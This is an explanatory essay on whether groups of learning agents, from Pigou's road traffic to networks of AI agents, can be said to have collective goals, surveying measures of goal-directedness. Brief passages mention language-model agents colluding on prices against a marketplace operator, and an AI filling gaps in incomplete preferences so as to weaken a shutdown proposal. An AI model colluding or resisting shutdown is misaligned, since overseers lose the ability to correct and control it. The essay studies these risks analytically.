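The search tool and the answering model can settle on short documents even if neither started with that aim. Saying the pair "wants" short documents would be a figure of speech. There is more reason to take such language seriously for the drivers on Pigou's two roads, because together they steadily lower one function, the potential φ. Each driver learns only from its own delay, and none stores φ or could calculate it.

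Suppose the narrow road becomes twice as slow, so that a trip on it takes 2x units of time instead of x. The potential φ becomes x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2, and drivers who are still learning shift until half of them take each road. If an accident pushes the narrow road's share down to 0.3, a trip on it takes 0.6 units, compared with 1 on the other road, and drivers return until the share is 1/2 again. If engineers then restore the old road, drivers move toward x = 1. Anyone who knows φ can predict these movements without knowing how many drivers there are or how large their learning steps are. People attribute goals to a foraging animal on similar evidence, without first looking for the goal in its brain.

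### Why settling is not enough

A marble in a bowl also behaves this way, though few people would say that it has a goal. It rolls to the lowest point, returns there after a push, and settles at a new lowest point if somebody tilts the bowl.

It is also too easy to find a function that a group maximises. Any joint action maximises the function that equals 1 for that action and 0 for all others. We could say that the writer and the reader want the old format because they both use it, but we could say the same about the new format if they both used that instead. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that any measure of goals has to rule out such made-to-fit functions.

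If the observer must name the function in advance, some groups no longer count as having a goal. If the goal of the team with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.6 is G, the team fails to achieve it from about a third of all starting pairs. Defining the goal as whichever mode the team reaches makes the goal depend on where the team started. The writer and the reader with opposed rewards cycle under their mean dynamics, so they do not steadily raise any function of their joint behaviour.

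### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed taking the "intentional stance", or treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, when this predicts its behavior well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, while Newtonian physics predicts the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule ("heat when it is too cold") and a goal ("stay close to the set temperature") are about equally short. For a network that plays the board game go, a mechanical description is a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" is only four words and predicts a lot.

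Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a probability. Their observer starts with even odds that a system is a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal. After watching the system, the observer calculates

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that descriptions of that kind gave to the observed actions, averaged over all such descriptions.

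They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move, while the agents tried to reach a balloon. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the result depended on what the observer assumed about agents. The odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device if agents never changed their goals, but favoured an agent by an even larger factor if they occasionally did.

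So how good an agent the team appears to be depends on which goals the observer considers. A team at (old, old) looks like a poor agent if G is the only possible goal considered, but a perfect one if the possible goals include "use the old format".

### Changing the world and watching the response

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would look like an agent trying to stop the flow. They define agents instead as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay where it is if the pipe were wider.

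The test also separates ends from means. Suppose a mouse on slippery ice is looking for cheese. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the other side, the mouse learns to go that way. It also adapts to how slippery the ice is, but it stops doing so if the experimenters make its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. Reaching a particular position was therefore only a means of getting the cheese.

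The toll on the narrow road works as an experiment of this kind. It changes what each driver pays without changing how long any split of the traffic takes. The crowd moves from x = 1 to x = 1/2, as it does when the road becomes twice as slow. A crowd whose only goal was a low total travel time would already have been at 1/2 and would have ignored the toll. If the toll is removed and each driver on the narrow road also causes 0.5 units of harm to the people who live there, the best split for everybody together is x = 1/4, but the drivers do not react to the harm. The crowd adapts to the drivers' own travel times and tolls, so by this test neither total travel time nor the residents' welfare is one of its goals.

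The result can also depend on whether the parts are still learning. If every driver has stopped learning and always takes the narrow road, doubling its delay won't change their routes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained AI policy that no longer learns generally isn't an agent by their definition, although the policy and its training process together are.

The test is less reliable for counting agents. Kenton and colleagues assign all decisions that serve the same goal to one agent. They acknowledge that this wrongly merges a human and a robot assistant who share a goal. It would also merge the writer and the reader whenever both receive G, even when they are stuck at (old, old) because they cannot switch together. What counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the observer includes. An observer who records only x, rather than each driver's choice, may see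 one agent instead of many.

### A score for the crowd

MacDermott and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, measure how strongly behaviour points to a given goal. They write the goal as a utility function U and use it to make a family of predictions. For a single choice, these are

P(action) ∝ e^(β · U(action)),

where β sets how consistently the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at negative values it tries to make U low. The score is the average log-probability that the best of these predictions gives to the system's actual choices, minus the log-probability from a random guess. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For one that always does, it is 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

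We score the drivers by treating the crowd as choosing x from 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, so the highest possible score is log 5, or about 1.61. The crowd ends at x = 1 on the original road and at x = 1/2 on the slower road. The last column of the table weights both roads equally.

| Candidate goal | Original road only | Original and slower road |
|---|---|---|
| Low potential φ | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Many drivers on the narrow road | 1.61 | 0.27 |
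| Low total travel time | 0.92 | 0.02 |

On the original road alone, we cannot distinguish the potential from a simple preference for the narrow road. The score of 0.92 for total travel time is misleading because it comes from a negative β. Total time is highest when x is 0 or 1, so the goal of maximizing it predicts the crowd's behaviour fairly well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign. With the slower road included, only the potential still gets the maximum score.

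Yet the goal "make the two roads equally slow" would also score 1.61 in both columns. If the travel time on the narrow road is kx, the slope of the potential φ is kx − 1, which is also the difference between the two travel times. The potential is therefore lowest where the two times are as close as they can be, whatever k is, so we can't distinguish minimizing the potential from equalizing the travel times by recording only where the crowd settles.

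The same score also applies to the groups that fit the idea of a goal less well. A team that reaches the payoff of 0.9 from two thirds of starts and 0.6 from the other third scores 0.66 for the goal G, about half the maximum of 1.39. The writer and the reader with opposed rewards take each of their four joint actions a quarter of the time over a complete loop. No prediction then beats a random guess, so the pair scores zero for every utility function over joint actions.

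MacDermott and colleagues point out that a low score can also mean that the observer left out the variable that matters. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and many slightly different goals fit the same behaviour. For example, a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They also consider two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, so the single-agent model no longer applies. A game-theoretic model can handle the pair, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

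We can avoid that calculation by ignoring the individual drivers and treating the crowd's x as a single choice. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of interacting agents. This is good advice for learning automata, because we can predict what the crowd will do from their mean dynamics, whether or not we call φ its goal.

### Agents made of agents

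Jan Kulveit's research group studies the mathematics of complex systems of humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit asks when a collection of agents, such as a company with its departments, is itself an agent. His working answer is to apply Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals, to both the collection and its members and see whether it is useful at each level.

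Kulveit thinks that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems. The theory should describe the whole and its parts with the same kind of object, and let each level have its own beliefs as well as goals about other levels, just as a company may want its employees to be more loyal. It might also apply inside a single AI model, if training the model to be both helpful and harmless produces parts that track different objectives. Kulveit sees promise in active inference, an account of the brain that treats goals as a kind of belief.

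A reader who commented on the essay proposed what they called an extremely simplistic model, in which a group has "collective intent" if its joint choice is the single best one for some utility function, given some beliefs about everything outside the group. Suppose two players in matching pennies each flip a coin. Each player can have intent, because it may believe that the other's choice depends on its own. The pair cannot, because for any utility function over the outcomes, some definite pair of choices does at least as well as the coins. This gives a precise sense in which the parts can have goals while the whole has none. The weakness is that any definite joint action, (old, old) as much as (new, new), meets the criterion, because it is the single best choice for the utility function that equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

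### Can separate goals merge into one?

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked what financial markets maximise. His first answer was that a market of traders who each maximise a utility function need not maximise one itself, because its choices depend on its history. Such a market resembles a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. It has no preference between some options, and keeps whichever it already has.

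*Why Not Subagents?* retracts part of this answer, after Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that the members of such a committee have a reason to merge their goals. In its main example, two people called David and John share a pizza and swap its topping only if both prefer the new one:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

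John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, John refuses, and if they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni, David refuses. They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Under the contract, John gives up the right to refuse anchovy with some probability, and David gives up the right to refuse pepperoni with another. If they choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only net effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni some of the time. If this happens 10 per cent of the time, each gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth argues that members have a reason to keep making such contracts until the committee's choices fit a single utility function.

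The argument assumes that the members hold the same beliefs about future offers, that their bargaining does not break down, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. But a designer or a training process could do the planning for them. If the argument holds, it weakens Elliott Thornley's proposal to solve the shutdown problem with incomplete preferences, since an AI system might fill the gaps in its preferences.

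The two programs that share a network link could also gain from a contract to send data politely. A writer and a reader stuck at (old, old) could agree to switch together. Learning automata cannot make agreements, but language-model agents may be able to, so a group of them could come to act like a single agent. The group's goal would be whatever its members agreed on. For example, two sellers could agree on high prices, against the wishes of the marketplace operator.

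Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a split over how to assign credit among researchers who followed Holland. The "Michigan" camp continued to credit individual rules, as in the bucket brigade, and had trouble with parasites, rules that gained credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything. The "Pittsburgh" camp scored whole sets of rules, which survived or disappeared together. Demski compares Michigan systems to a company that promotes its best employees, and Pittsburgh systems to customers who choose between companies.

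It makes more sense to ascribe a goal to a Pittsburgh rule set than to a Michigan one. The rules in a Pittsburgh set were kept because of how well the whole set performed, whereas a Michigan rule may have survived by exploiting the others. However, a score for the whole set does not show which rules helped.

In *Partial Agency*, Demski notes that in game theory a player's strategy affects its payoff directly, through its actions, and indirectly, because the other players know the strategy. Nash equilibrium accounts for only the direct effect. Learning automata have a similar limitation. If the writer at (old, old) kept choosing "new", it would lose reward at first, but the reader would eventually follow, and both would earn more. The writer's learning rule does not take this later gain into account.

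### General intelligence spread over many agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" network of agents that each fall short of it. One agent might find a company's filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while an orchestrator divides up the work and writes the report. The network can then produce a financial analysis that none of its members could produce alone.

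Tomašev and colleagues describe two kinds of network. Some would resemble companies. Drawing on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, they argue that a group can have beliefs and motives that differ from its members'. Others would resemble markets, in which prices combine many separate decisions. In the economy they imagine, general intelligence would be a "state of affairs" rather than a thing. Such an ability does not imply a goal, since the network that writes financial reports may do so only when somebody asks.

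To recognise a patchwork, they suggest looking for tasks that the network routinely solves and no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These are signs of collective ability. To identify a collective goal, an observer would also have to change the network's circumstances and see which outcomes it restores, as with the drivers and the toll.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that knowing about the individual agents may not be enough to predict harmful collective behaviour. Their examples are collusion and failures of coordination, for which they cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Neither example requires the group to be an agent. A team at (old, old) has failed to coordinate without having a goal of its own, and Q-learners can keep prices high because they stopped exploring too soon. Developers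 therefore have reason to guard against collective harm whether or not they believe that groups can have goals.

A group that adapts towards a harmful outcome is harder to correct than a team stuck at a bad equilibrium, because the group will drift back after each correction, as in the reset test, unless the engineer changes the rewards.

Sceptics can reply that many such networks have an orchestrator, and that its goal is the one to check. That is a reasonable starting point when the orchestrator assigns all the work, but Tomašev and colleagues think such a network could also form without one, as agents borrow or buy skills from each other. Even when everyone can see how a network is organised, they may disagree about how to describe it. *A Phylogeny of Agents* considers a company run entirely by AI agents, which one observer might describe as a market and another as a single system that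 maximises utility. It argues that the company could count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

### Checking the parts one at a time

An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, can have a goal that neither of its parts has. The critic learns to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor does not respond to a change in how its actions affect the world. Viewed separately, the critic only makes predictions and the actor only follows them, but together they seek reward. Kenton and colleagues also show that a plausible model of the system that treats only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

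Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole. If no part can send data out of the system, whatever input it receives, and data has no other way out, the system cannot leak data. An inspector can establish this by checking one part at a time. If an agent has one automaton in each state, as in Wheeler and Narendra's scheme, and keeps visiting every state, separate checks can even establish that its whole policy is the best one.

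When the members of a team act at the same moment, the same checks show only that the team is at an equilibrium. The results also depend on what each member's partners do. For example, which format is better for the writer depends on how often the reader picks "new". The checks also don't show where the writer and reader will end up once both are learning.

Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. If a system has 20 parts with two possible behaviours each, 40 tests cover each behaviour of each part, but there are more than a million combinations. An inspector who knows the rewards can sometimes calculate a potential function instead and look for its peaks. Otherwise, the inspector has to run the parts together, from several starting points and while they are still learning. These tests have to be repeated when a part changes, so upgrading the answering model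 means testing the search tool again.
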